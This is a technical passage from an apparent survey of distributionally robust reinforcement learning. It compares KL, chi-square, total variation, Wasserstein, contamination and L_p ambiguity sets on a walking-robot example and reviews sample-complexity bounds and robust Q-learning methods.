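Equality holds when the adversary multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that falls linearly as the value rises, whereas the KL adversary's factor falls exponentially. For the fast gait, $9-\sqrt{0.273\times 9}$ gives the expected 7.43. Setting $\rho = 2\delta$ gives the small-radius formula for the KL ball, because KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence when the change is small.

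At larger radii, the straight line can give the best outcomes negative probabilities. The adversary then sets those probabilities to zero, and the dual in Huang and colleagues handles this case:

$$\max_{\tau}\Big\{\tau-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(\tau-V,0)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

This is again a search over one number, so computation gives little reason to prefer chi-square to KL. The two sets differ more in their effect on rare events. The next table uses the radii from the first table and shows the highest slip probability each set allows for several nominal slip probabilities.

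| Nominal slip probability | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.587 |

Multiplying a small probability $p$ by a large factor $k$ adds about $p(k-1)^2$ to the chi-square divergence but only about $pk\log k$ to the KL divergence. The chi-square ball therefore protects less against rare failures becoming much more common. It protects more against good outcomes disappearing. Removing an outcome of nominal probability $p$ gives a chi-square divergence of $p/(1-p)$, so a chi-square ball of radius 0.273 allows the removal of any outcome with a probability of up to 21 per cent. For the KL ball of radius 0.1, the limit is 9.5 per cent.

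Both balls suit deployments where the possible outcomes are the same as in training but occur at different rates. Yang and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy trained on data from one hospital and used in another. The balls suit this example if patients in both hospitals move between the same recorded conditions.

### Wasserstein distance

The sets so far ignore how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to the lowest cost of turning one pile of sand into another, where moving sand costs its amount times the distance. In symbols,

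$$W_1(P,P_0) = \min_{\kappa}\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\,\kappa(x,y),$$

where $\kappa(x,y)$ is the probability moved from $x$ to $y$, and the moves together turn $P_0$ into $P$.

Suppose a deterministic simulator puts the robot at a single point after each step, and the real robot always ends up 2 cm to the left. The Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions is 2 cm. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits small positioning errors, such as those from poor calibration or a worn joint.

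The dual puts a price $\eta$ on each unit of distance:

$$\max_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\Big[\min_{y}\big(V(y)+\eta\,d(z,y)\big)\Big]-\eta\rho\Big\}.$$

With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary searches, for each nominal outcome $z$, for a state $y$ whose low value outweighs a penalty proportional to its distance from $z$. With $n$ nominal outcomes and $S$ states, each trial value of the penalty coefficient takes $nS$ comparisons, whereas the KL dual needs only one pass over the $n$ outcomes. In a continuous state space, finding each $y$ is a separate optimisation problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) describes an approximate method that samples next states, searches for a low-value displacement of each one, and adjusts the penalty coefficient according to whether the average displacement exceeds the radius.

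A $W_1$ ball limits only the average displacement, so a radius of 5 cm still lets one outcome in a thousand move by 50 m. Higher orders of the distance give long moves more weight. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) defines its balls with $W_q$, which averages the $q$th power of the distance and then takes the $q$th root. Grand-Clément also includes the limiting case $W_\infty$, where the radius limits the longest move.

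A Wasserstein ball can also contain distributions over whole transition kernels, rather than over next states. Derman and Mannor estimate a separate kernel from each episode and center the ball on the resulting distribution over kernels. They show that a policy's worst-case value is at least its average value over the estimated kernels minus a constant times the radius. The simplest version of this bound doesn't require a robust Bellman recursion, but its constant is the same for every policy, so it ranks policies exactly as the plain average does.

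### Contamination

A contamination set mixes the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\big\{(1-R)\,P_0 + R\,Q \;:\; Q \text{ any distribution over states}\big\},$$

where $R$, between 0 and 1, is the share of steps that the adversary controls. The adversary uses that share to send the robot to the worst state, so the worst case is

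$$(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V] + R\,\min_{s}V(s).$$

The R-contamination set takes the least computation of all the sets, because the planner finds the minimum of the value function over the states once and uses it for every state-action pair. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the set for random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers. For example, someone in a warehouse might occasionally knock the robot over, regardless of what it is doing.

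The simple formula has a drawback. Let $m$ be the lowest robust value of any state. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]+\gamma R\,m.$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect the choice of action. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for the nominal kernel with a lower discount factor, $\gamma(1-R)$, which for the robot is $0.9\times 0.826\approx 0.743$. The robot walks fast because it gives less weight to future rewards, not because of anything specific to either gait. A designer who expects some floors to be less reliable than others has to give those floors a larger $R$.

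Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this set as equivalent to action robustness, in which an adversary sometimes interferes with the agent's action. The two are equivalent only if some available action could lead to the worst state, because an adversary that controls the agent's actions can only send it to states those actions could reach.

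*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restricts the contamination to neighbouring states. This stops the adversary from sending a robot across a warehouse in one step, but the designer has to decide which states count as neighbours.

### L_p balls

An $L_p$ ball limits the norm of the change in the probabilities:

$$\|P-P_0\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s'}|P(s')-P_0(s')|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\beta.$$

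The slip probability of 0.257 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.157 and an $L_1$ radius of twice that, 0.314. The corresponding $L_2$ radius is 0.222. The $L_\infty$ radius, which limits the change in any single probability, is 0.157.

For these balls, Kumar, Derman and colleagues use a worst case with a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V]-\beta\,\kappa_q(V), \qquad \kappa_q(V)=\min_{w}\|V-w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

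The changes in probability add up to zero, so subtracting a constant $w$ from every value makes no difference, and the formula then follows from Hölder's inequality. The penalty depends only on the values and the radius, so the planner can compute $\kappa_q(V)$ once per pass. A robust update then takes about as long as an ordinary one.

The speed comes from ignoring the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Kumar, Derman and colleagues accept that their set may therefore contain absurd models and make policies too cautious. Suppose the model also includes a charging point worth 10, which the robot can't reach in one step. In the $L_2$ ball of radius 0.222, the worst "distribution" gives the charging point a probability of about $-0.09$ and raises the slip probability to 0.281. Adding the charging point lowers the formula's result from 7.43 to 7.19.

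For $p$ above 1, the worst case also depends on how finely the model divides the states. Suppose the simulator also records whether the robot ends up left or right of the centre line, both when it stays upright and when it falls, and the two sides are equally likely. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.157 can then raise the probability of each of the two fallen states by 0.157, so the slip probability can reach 0.414. The total variation, chi-square and KL balls still allow only 0.257.

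An advantage of the $L_1$ ball is that a simple formula gives its radius from data. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes a bound under which the ball contains the true distribution with probability $1-\alpha$ if

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\alpha}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations at the pair, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With two states, two actions, 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 0.34. With a thousand states it is 3.75. No two distributions can be more than 2 apart in $L_1$ distance, so that ball contains every distribution and the guarantee is useless.

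### When one set contains another

Pinsker's inequality links KL divergence to total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|P_0)}.$$

To prove it, we merge all the next states that $P$ makes more likely into one outcome and the rest into another. This leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence. If $q$ is the probability of the first outcome under $P$, the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $q$ is $1/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, which is at least 4. Since the divergence and its first derivative are both zero at the nominal distribution, the divergence is at least twice the square of the change in $q$.

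By Pinsker's inequality, the KL ball of radius 0.1 lies inside a total variation ball of radius $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.224$. The total variation ball allows the fast gait to slip with probability up to 0.324, well above the KL ball's maximum of 0.257. The inequality is nearly exact for an event with probability one half and much looser for rare events.

A few other containments are easy to derive:

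- By Jensen's inequality, $D(P\|P_0)\le\log\big(1+\chi^2(P\|P_0)\big)$. The KL ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the chi-square ball of radius $e^{0.1}-1\approx 0.105$, in which the slip probability reaches only 0.197.
- A contamination set with share $R$ lies inside the total variation ball of radius $R$, because only that share of the probability can move.
- The same contamination set lies inside the likelihood ball of radius $\log\big(1/(1-R)\big)$, because it keeps at least $1-R$ of every nominal probability.
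- If no two states are more than $L$ apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most $L$ times the total variation distance.

No KL ball contains a total variation ball of positive radius if some state lies outside the nominal support. If every state has a nominal probability of at least $p_{\min}$, then every $P$ in a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ satisfies $D(P\|P_0)\le\log(1+2\rho^2/p_{\min})$. This bound becomes very weak when some transitions are rare.

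Enlarging an ambiguity set can lower the robust value but never raise it, so the total variation ball is at least as conservative as the contamination set inside it. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) wrongly calls the ball less conservative. The next table shows how much larger sets lower the robust value in the example with three outcomes. Each set has the smallest radius at which it contains the worst distribution from the KL ball of radius 0.1.

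| Next state | Value | Nominal | KL, 0.1 | Chi-square, 0.256 | Total variation, 0.179 | Contamination, 0.224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 10 | 0.8 | 0.621 | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Stumbling | 5 | 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.279 | 0.302 |
| Expected value | | 8.5 | 6.89 | 6.88 | 6.71 | 6.59 |

As with the product sets discussed earlier, a valid lower bound can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a designer thinks the KL ball of radius 0.1 is the right ambiguity set but plans with the total variation ball of radius 0.224 because it is easier to compute. Under this larger ball, slow walking has a robust value of 1.33 and fast walking 2.56, so the robot walks fast. Under the KL ball, fast walking guarantees only 3.02, while slow walking guarantees 4.

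Containment can be even less useful with the Wasserstein distance. In a warehouse 50 m across, the Wasserstein ball obtained from Pinsker's inequality has a radius of about 11 m, which allows the robot to land 11 m from its simulated position on every step.

### An edge that the simulator never reaches

Suppose the robot has to cross a loading dock with an open edge. The near route passes 0.5 m from the edge, and the far route, which is longer, passes 2 m from it. The reward is 10 for completing the near route, 9.5 for completing the far route, and 0 for going over the edge. Each crossing counts as a single step to keep the arithmetic short. In the simulator, the robot always stays exactly on its route, so it never goes over the edge.

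A KL ball does not let the adversary push any outcomes over the edge, so the robot takes the near route at any radius. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary push a share $\rho/d$ of the outcomes over an edge at distance $d$. At a radius of 5 cm, that share is 10 per cent on the near route and 2.5 per cent on the far one.

| Set | Robust value, near route | Robust value, far route |
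|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-square, any radius | 10 | 9.5 |
| Total variation, 0.157 | 8.43 | 8.01 |
| Contamination, 0.174 | 8.26 | 7.84 |
| Wasserstein $W_1$, 5 cm | 9.00 | 9.26 |

Only the Wasserstein ball makes the robot take the far route. The total variation, contamination and likelihood sets include the edge, but they make a fall equally likely on both routes, so they lower the value of both without favouring the far one. Contamination restricted to neighbouring states could favour the far route if the edge counts as a neighbour of the near route only. If "neighbour" means a state the simulated robot can reach, the restricted set again excludes the edge.

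The Wasserstein result depends on choices that the designer can't settle using the simulator. The far route is better only if the radius exceeds about 3.3 cm. The choice of distance can also reverse the result. Suppose the ground is 1 m below the dock and the designer measures straight-line distance to the spot where the robot would land. The distances become 1.12 m and 2.24 m, and the robust values become 9.55 for the near route and 9.29 for the far one, so the robot should take the near route. The near route is also better with the original distances if the designer uses $W_2$ instead of $W_1$. The share over the edge is then $(\rho/d)^2$, which makes the near route worth 9.90 and the far one 9.49.

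Metres are a natural unit for position, but a robot's state usually also includes its speed and heading, so the designer has to decide how many centimetres are equivalent to one degree. A guard rail is another difficulty because it keeps the robot from going over the edge but doesn't change the straight-line distance to that edge. The designer has to define the distance to account for the rail or remove the states beyond it.

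Smoothing the nominal kernel would also let a KL ball include the edge, but the designer would have to choose a nominal probability of going over the edge on each route. Distances are often easier to justify, because an engineer can measure how far a real robot strays from its intended path.

### Physical parameters and randomised simulators

A designer can also build an ambiguity set by varying the physical quantities that determine the transition probabilities. If $P_\theta$ is the kernel for friction, load or motor strength $\theta$, the set contains $P_\theta$ for every $\theta$ in some range. These kernels can give positive probability to next states that were impossible on the original training floor. Suppose that, in the simulator, a floor slippery enough to raise the fast gait's slip probability to 0.257 also makes the slow gait slip on 1 per cent of its steps. In that worst case,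 slow walking is worth 3.67 and fast walking 3.02. The KL ball keeps the slow gait's slip probability at zero, while the total variation ball in the first table allows it to reach 15.7 per cent.

An ambiguity set defined by a physical parameter such as friction leaves out any real floor that the model cannot represent, as does a KL ball restricted to a parametric model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* criticises methods that perturb predefined environmental parameters because they do not measure robustness to changes in the transition kernel. Because the same friction value applies at every state-action pair, the set is not a product over those pairs, and the usual robust Bellman recursion may be too pessimistic.

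*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines the two approaches by searching over a simulator's parameters for the worst dynamics whose average Wasserstein distance from the reference dynamics is within a limit. The algorithm needs a simulator with adjustable parameters but doesn't need to know or learn the reference dynamics explicitly.

If the designer has only a few candidate environments, a set of mixtures is simpler than a KL ball. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the ambiguity set by mixing several kernels, such as one for each pattern of customer demand. The designer doesn't need to choose a radius, because the set grows as the kernels differ more. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so when the mixture can vary freely between state-action pairs, the worst mixture at each pair puts all its weight on one kernel.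 For the dry and wet floors described earlier, with slip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25, the worst case is the wet floor, and always walking fast is worth 3.08.

Training over randomised simulators, often called domain randomisation, uses the same kind of parameters with a different objective. The program draws new parameters for each episode and learns a policy that does well on average over the draws. Suppose the slip probability $q$ is equally likely to take any value from 0.05 to 0.25. Always walking fast is worth $1/(0.1+0.9q)$ on a floor with slip probability $q$, and the average over all floors is

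$$\frac{1}{0.2}\int_{0.05}^{0.25}\frac{dq}{0.1+0.9q}\approx 4.48.$$

Fast walking's average of 4.48 exceeds the 4 from slow walking, if the slow gait never slips on these floors, so the robot learns to walk fast. Max-min over the same range would choose slow walking. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst floors are. It is higher than the 4.26 from a floor with the average slip probability of 0.15, because the gain on good floors outweighs the loss on bad ones. Sampling slippery floors more often would make the policy more cautious, but the result would still depend on the sampling probabilities, and training on random floors gives no guarantee for any particular floor.

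In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) object that robust control, domain randomisation and related approaches are typically heuristic, make strong assumptions about the shift, or need access to the deployment environment during learning. They propose that a program that imitates an expert should be able to stop. Their method continues only while a small group of policies, all consistent with the training demonstrations, agree on the next action. It needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the deployment environment, but not of the expert's actions. For a robot on a loading dock, stopping near an unfamiliar edge may be better than any plan based on a guessed probability of going over it. Stopping doesn't help when it is itself dangerous, or when the robot has already slipped.

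### The sets side by side

| Set | Can it add next states outside the nominal support? | Does it use distances between states? | One-step computation | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | No | No | Search over one number | Known outcomes at different rates, including rare failures that become much more common |
| Chi-square ball | No | No | Closed form at small radii, otherwise a search over one number | Estimation error and moderate changes in common outcomes |
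| Total variation ball | Yes | No | Sort the next states by value | A limited chance that anything could happen |
| Wasserstein ball | Yes, at a cost that rises with distance | Yes | Search over a price, with a minimum over destinations for each outcome | Positioning errors and other small displacements |
| Contamination set | Yes | No | One minimum over all states | Occasional knocks, attacks and outliers |
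| $L_p$ ball | Yes | No | Closed form if the set may include negative probabilities | Large problems where speed matters most |
| Physical parameters | Yes, if the simulator can produce them | Only through the physics | Search over the parameters, often without an exact recursion | A shift with a known physical cause |
| Randomised simulators | Yes, if the simulator can produce them | Only through the physics | Ordinary training, with no worst case | Many plausible environments whose frequencies the designer can estimate |

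## Learning with a KL ball and testing the result

The comparisons so far assumed that the nominal kernel is known. A learning algorithm must estimate it from samples, and an error in the estimate can change the worst case much more than the ordinary average. The usual measure of difficulty is sample complexity, the number of samples a method needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

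Chen and colleagues distinguish three settings by how the program collects its data. With a generative model, the program can request a sampled next state for any state-action pair. In online learning, it sees only the states its own actions lead to. In offline learning, it has a fixed set of past records. Most results for KL balls assume a generative model, which removes the problem of exploration.

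### The plug-in method

The simplest method estimates the nominal kernel and then plans as if the estimate were exact:

1. Request $N$ next states for every state-action pair.
2. Use the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel.
3. Put a KL ball of radius $\delta$ around each estimated distribution.
4. Run robust value iteration, and take the best action in each state.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, this takes $NSA$ samples. In their 2026 paper on KL balls, Wang and colleagues show that $\log\big(24/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)\big)/\log(1/\gamma)$ passes of value iteration are enough, which is 96 passes for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It is harder to determine how large $N$ must be.

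Suppose the designer uses a radius of 0.1 for the robot, so the correct robust choice is to walk slowly. The estimate for the slow gait is always right, because that gait never slips in the simulator. The estimate for the fast gait varies, and the planner wrongly chooses to walk fast if the estimated slip probability is below about 0.047. With 20 sampled fast steps, it makes this mistake only if none is a slip, which has a probability of 12 per cent. With 100 steps, it makes the mistake if four or fewer are slips, which has a probability of 2.4 per cent. The wrong policy has a robust value of 3.02, compared with 4 for the correct one.

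Rare transitions need far more data, because if the data contain no slips, every model in the KL ball around them also rules out slips. Suppose the slow gait slips once in 10,000 steps in the simulator, which gives slow walking a robust value of 3.33. A sample of 10,000 steps will contain no slip about 37 per cent of the time, and the planner then computes a robust value of 4.

### From exponential to polynomial bounds

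Ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model needs a number of samples of order

$$B = \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. Early bounds for KL balls were much larger. One of them, as Wang and colleagues list it, was of order $S^2A\,e^{1/(1-\gamma)}/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$. The exponential factor is about 22,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and more than $10^{43}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

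The exponential comes from the dual, which contains the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this average can be as small as $e^{-1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$. A small absolute error in a number that small becomes a large error in its logarithm.

Relative errors give a better bound. After $n$ samples, the estimate of a probability $p$ has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{np}$. If no estimated probability has a relative error above $x$, then the estimated average of any positive function also has a relative error of at most $x$, however small that average is. Its logarithm is therefore off by about $x$. The dual multiplies the logarithm by $\lambda$, which is at most $1/(\delta(1-\gamma))$, and value iteration can magnify a one-step error by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the final error to $\varepsilon$ gives

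$$n \approx \frac{1}{p_{\min}\,\delta^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state-action pair. The exponential has gone, and the smallest transition probability has taken its place.

Yang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2022, of order $S^2A/\big(\delta^2p_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$. They said it corrected the misconception that robust learning is exponentially harder than ordinary learning. The new bound is not always smaller, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ exceeds 22,000 once $p_{\min}$ is below 0.0067. The factor $1/\delta^2$ is also suspect. It grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but robust learning then turns into ordinary learning, so the number of samples needed can't grow without limit.

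Later work removed the dependence on small radii. For s-rectangular sets, Li and colleagues obtained a bound of order $SA/\big(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ that holds at every radius. Their abstract omits the factor $1/p_{\min}$, but their comparison of results includes it. At tiny radii, this bound is still $1/\big(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)\big)$ times $B$, a factor of 100 for the robot.

### How the cost depends on the radius

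The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues closes that gap at small radii. It bounds the noise in the worst-case estimate using the variance of the value function under the worst-case kernel. It also gives lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs on the hardest problems. The next table follows the theorems and gives each sample requirement as a multiple of $B$, except in the last row.

| Radius | Samples that suffice | Samples that are necessary |
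|---|---|---|
| Below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$ | 1 | 1 |
| From there to 1 | $\min\big\{e^{2\delta/p_{\min}},\,1+2\sqrt\delta/p_{\min},\,2/p_{\min}\big\}+\sqrt\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | 1 below $\delta = 1-\gamma$, then as in the next row |
| From 1 to $\log(1/p_{\min})$ | $1/p_{\min}+e^\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | $\max\big\{1,\,\delta e^\delta/(1-\gamma),\,\delta^2(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}\big\}$ |
| $\log(1/p_{\min})$ or more | $SA/p_{\min}$ in total | $SA/p_{\min}$ in total |

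At very small radii, learning a robust policy takes the same order of samples as learning a standard one. For the robot, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, this holds up to a radius of 0.01, where the fast gait can slip with probability up to 0.145. If the kernel contained a transition with probability 0.001, it would hold only up to a radius of 0.001.

At intermediate radii, the number of samples needed grows as the radius increases and as the rarest transition becomes less likely. The two new lower bounds each come from a separate family of hard problems. One shows that a radius of order 1 requires an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in samples even if no transition is rare. The other shows that rare transitions make learning harder, so the factor $1/p_{\min}$ is not just a weakness of the proofs. Both bounds assume $\gamma$ above 3/4 and a small $\varepsilon$, which for the robot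 at radius 0.1 means $\varepsilon$ below about 0.003.

Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the worst next state becomes certain in the worst case, and the number of samples needed no longer depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. The learner then needs only the set of possible next states, so its error is zero once it has seen them all. For an outcome with probability 0.1, 29 samples are enough to see it with probability above 95 per cent. A learner can use this only if it knows that the radius has passed the threshold. Otherwise it might estimate a slip probability of 0.1 as 0.08 and conclude that the threshold is $\log 12.5$ instead of $\log 10$.

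Just below the threshold, the bounds are larger by a factor of about $1/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$, which is a million for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The robot's fast gait shows why the bounds drop so suddenly. At a radius of 2.2, an error of 0.01 in the estimated slip probability changes the worst-case slip probability by about 0.015. At a radius of 2.303, the worst-case probability is 1 and the same error does not affect it.

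The upper and lower bounds match at very small radii and beyond the threshold. They also match, up to logarithms, at radii from 1 to the threshold if $p_{\min}$ is at least $1-\gamma$. The widest gap is near $\delta = 1-\gamma$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_{\min} = 0.001$:

| Radius | Samples that suffice | Samples that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 637 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2,010 | 100 |
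| 5 | 2,480 | 7,420 |

These are again multiples of $B$ without constants or logarithms, so the necessary number can exceed the sufficient one in the last row. At radius 0.1, nobody knows whether learning takes about as many samples as ordinary learning or several hundred times as many. The robot example uses this radius throughout, so the unresolved range includes ordinary radii.

The paper's introduction gives the largest gap as the greater of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, which would be 100 here. Its theorems leave a gap of order $\sqrt{1-\gamma}/p_{\min}$, or about 316. The paper's summary for very small $p_{\min}$ is too pessimistic for radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, where it uses the ordinary lower bound although the stronger ones apply.

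### Why rare transitions matter more for KL

The adversary multiplies nominal probabilities, so it also multiplies the errors in them. For the fast gait at radius 0.1, raising the nominal slip probability by 0.001 raises the worst-case probability by about 0.0015. If the nominal probability is one in 10,000, the worst-case probability rises about 41 times as fast as the nominal one. Estimating the worst-case probability to the same standard error then takes $41^2$, or about 1,700, times as many samples as estimating the nominal one. For a standard error of 0.001, that is about 170,000 samples instead of 100.

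Other sets give different standard errors for the worst-case slip probability. In the next table, each set has the radius that earlier gave the fast gait the same worst case. Each entry is the number $c$ for which the standard error is about $c/\sqrt n$ when $n$ is much larger than one over the nominal slip probability.

| Nominal slip probability | No robustness | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
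|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.26 | 5.9 |

The total variation adversary adds 0.157 to the slip probability whatever the estimate is, so it doesn't magnify the error. The chi-square adversary adds a multiple of the standard deviation, which keeps $c$ close to a constant. Only the values in the KL column grow without limit as the slip becomes rarer. A designer who wants the KL ball's stronger protection against rare failures therefore needs more samples.

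The published rates follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues quote a rate for total variation of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1\delta,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\},$$

which upper and lower bounds share. It never exceeds $B$ and falls as the radius grows. For chi-square, the upper bound is $B$ times $1+\max\{\delta,\sqrt\delta\}/(1-\gamma)$, and the lower bound is $B$ times $1+\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Neither rate contains $p_{\min}$.

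Yang and colleagues concluded from their bounds that robust learning can need fewer samples than ordinary learning when the ambiguity set is large. The later rates confirm this for total variation but contradict it for chi-square, because the chi-square lower bound is never below $B$.

### Why one sampled next state is not enough

The plug-in method is model-based, meaning it stores an estimate of the whole kernel. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the kernel can have ten million entries. Model-free methods store only the value of each action in each state, written $Q(s,a)$, which is 10,000 numbers here.

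The standard model-free method is Q-learning. After seeing one next state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. A target based on a single next state is noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates because the ordinary Bellman equation is linear in the transition probabilities.

The worst case over a KL ball is not linear in the transition probabilities. With one sample, the estimated distribution puts all its probability on the state that occurred, and the KL ball around it contains no other distribution. The estimated worst case is therefore the value of that state. Over many samples, these estimates average to the ordinary expected value, so the learning algorithm would learn the non-robust policy at any radius.

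More samples per update reduce the error. For the fast gait at radius 0.1, with values of 10 for upright and 0 for fallen, the average estimates are:

| Samples per update | Average estimated worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.60 |
| 10 | 7.86 |
| 100 | 7.45 |
| Exact | 7.43 |

The estimated worst cases are too optimistic on average. If $P$ is in the ball around one centre and $Q$ is in the ball around another, their equal mixture is in the ball around the equal mixture of the centres. The worst case at that mixture of centres is therefore no higher than the average of the two worst cases. By Jensen's inequality, the average estimated worst case is at least the worst case at the average centre, which is the true centre.

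The plug-in method has this bias too, but it hardly matters there because it shrinks like $1/n$, while the random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At 100 samples, the bias is about 0.02 and the random error about 0.46. By contrast, a model-free method makes many updates, which average out the random error but leave the bias in place.

### Using several samples per update

The direct remedy is to draw enough samples in every update to make the bias negligible. Since the bias shrinks like $1/n$, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples per update. Wang and Zhang object that such a method in effect re-estimates the transition probabilities at each state, so it isn't model-free in the usual sense.

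Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias more cheaply. Liu and co-authors brought it into distributionally robust Q-learning in 2022. Write $f_n$ for the worst case estimated from $n$ samples. The exact worst case is the one-sample estimate plus an endless series of corrections, each from doubling the sample:

$$f_\infty = \mathbb{E}[f_1] + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[f_{2^{k+1}} - f_{2^k}\big].$$

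In the robot example, the first correction is $8.60 - 9.00 = -0.40$, and all the corrections sum to $-1.57$. The program picks one level $k$ at random, draws $2^{k+1}$ samples, computes the correction for that level and divides it by the probability of picking that level. High levels are picked rarely, but the division gives them more weight, so the expected result exactly equals the sum of all the corrections.

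It is difficult to decide how often to pick the high levels. If each level is half as likely as the one before, every level adds the same expected number of samples, so the total over infinitely many levels is infinite. If the probabilities fall faster, the expected total is finite, but the rare corrections get very large weights and the estimate may become too noisy. In a 2024 paper on model-free learning, Wang and colleagues point out that the original versions used probabilities that made the expected sample size infinite. A later version for KL had a finite expected sample size but relied on a restrictive assumption.

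Their own method sets a threshold on the level. The program computes the multilevel correction as before if the level is below the threshold, and otherwise uses a simpler estimate that takes fewer samples. This brings back a bias, which falls exponentially as the threshold rises. If each level is half as likely as the last and the program allows seven levels, it never draws more than 128 samples and draws about seven on average. Its bias is then close to that of a 128-sample estimate, or about 0.015 in the robot example.

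The method needs on the order of $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\big)$ samples for total variation and chi-square. KL adds a factor of $1/p_{\min}^2$, compared with $1/p_{\min}^6$ and $1/p_{\min}^3$ in earlier model-free work. At $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the factor is 100 for this method and a million and 1,000 for the earlier ones. But one of the earlier methods uses variance reduction and has $(1-\gamma)^4$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^5$. The paper's definition of KL divergence has its arguments mixed up, but its dual formula matches the KL ball defined here.

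All these bounds are larger than the best ones for the plug-in method. According to Chen and colleagues, standard versions of Q-learning also fail to reach the best sample complexity in some regimes of ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider it an open question whether model-free methods can reach it in every regime and still use less memory.

### Tracking the mean and the variance

Other methods do use one sample per update. In 2023, Liang and co-authors proposed one that learns from a single trajectory and updates three estimates at different speeds. They proved that it converges but not how fast. A second method from the same year has a proven rate, but it is slower than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. In 2026, Wang and Zhang reached the usual rate on a slightly different problem, which replaces the exact worst case with its small-radius approximation, the mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times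 the standard deviation.

The standard deviation is still not linear in the transition probabilities, so a single sample would give a biased estimate of it. But it depends only on the mean value of the next state and the mean of the squared value, and each of these is linear. The method, which they call Mean-Variance Stochastic Approximation, keeps a running estimate of both:

1. For each state-action pair, use the current estimates $m$ of the mean and $g$ of the mean square to compute the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{g - m^2 + \epsilon_0}$, where $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that keeps the square root well behaved.
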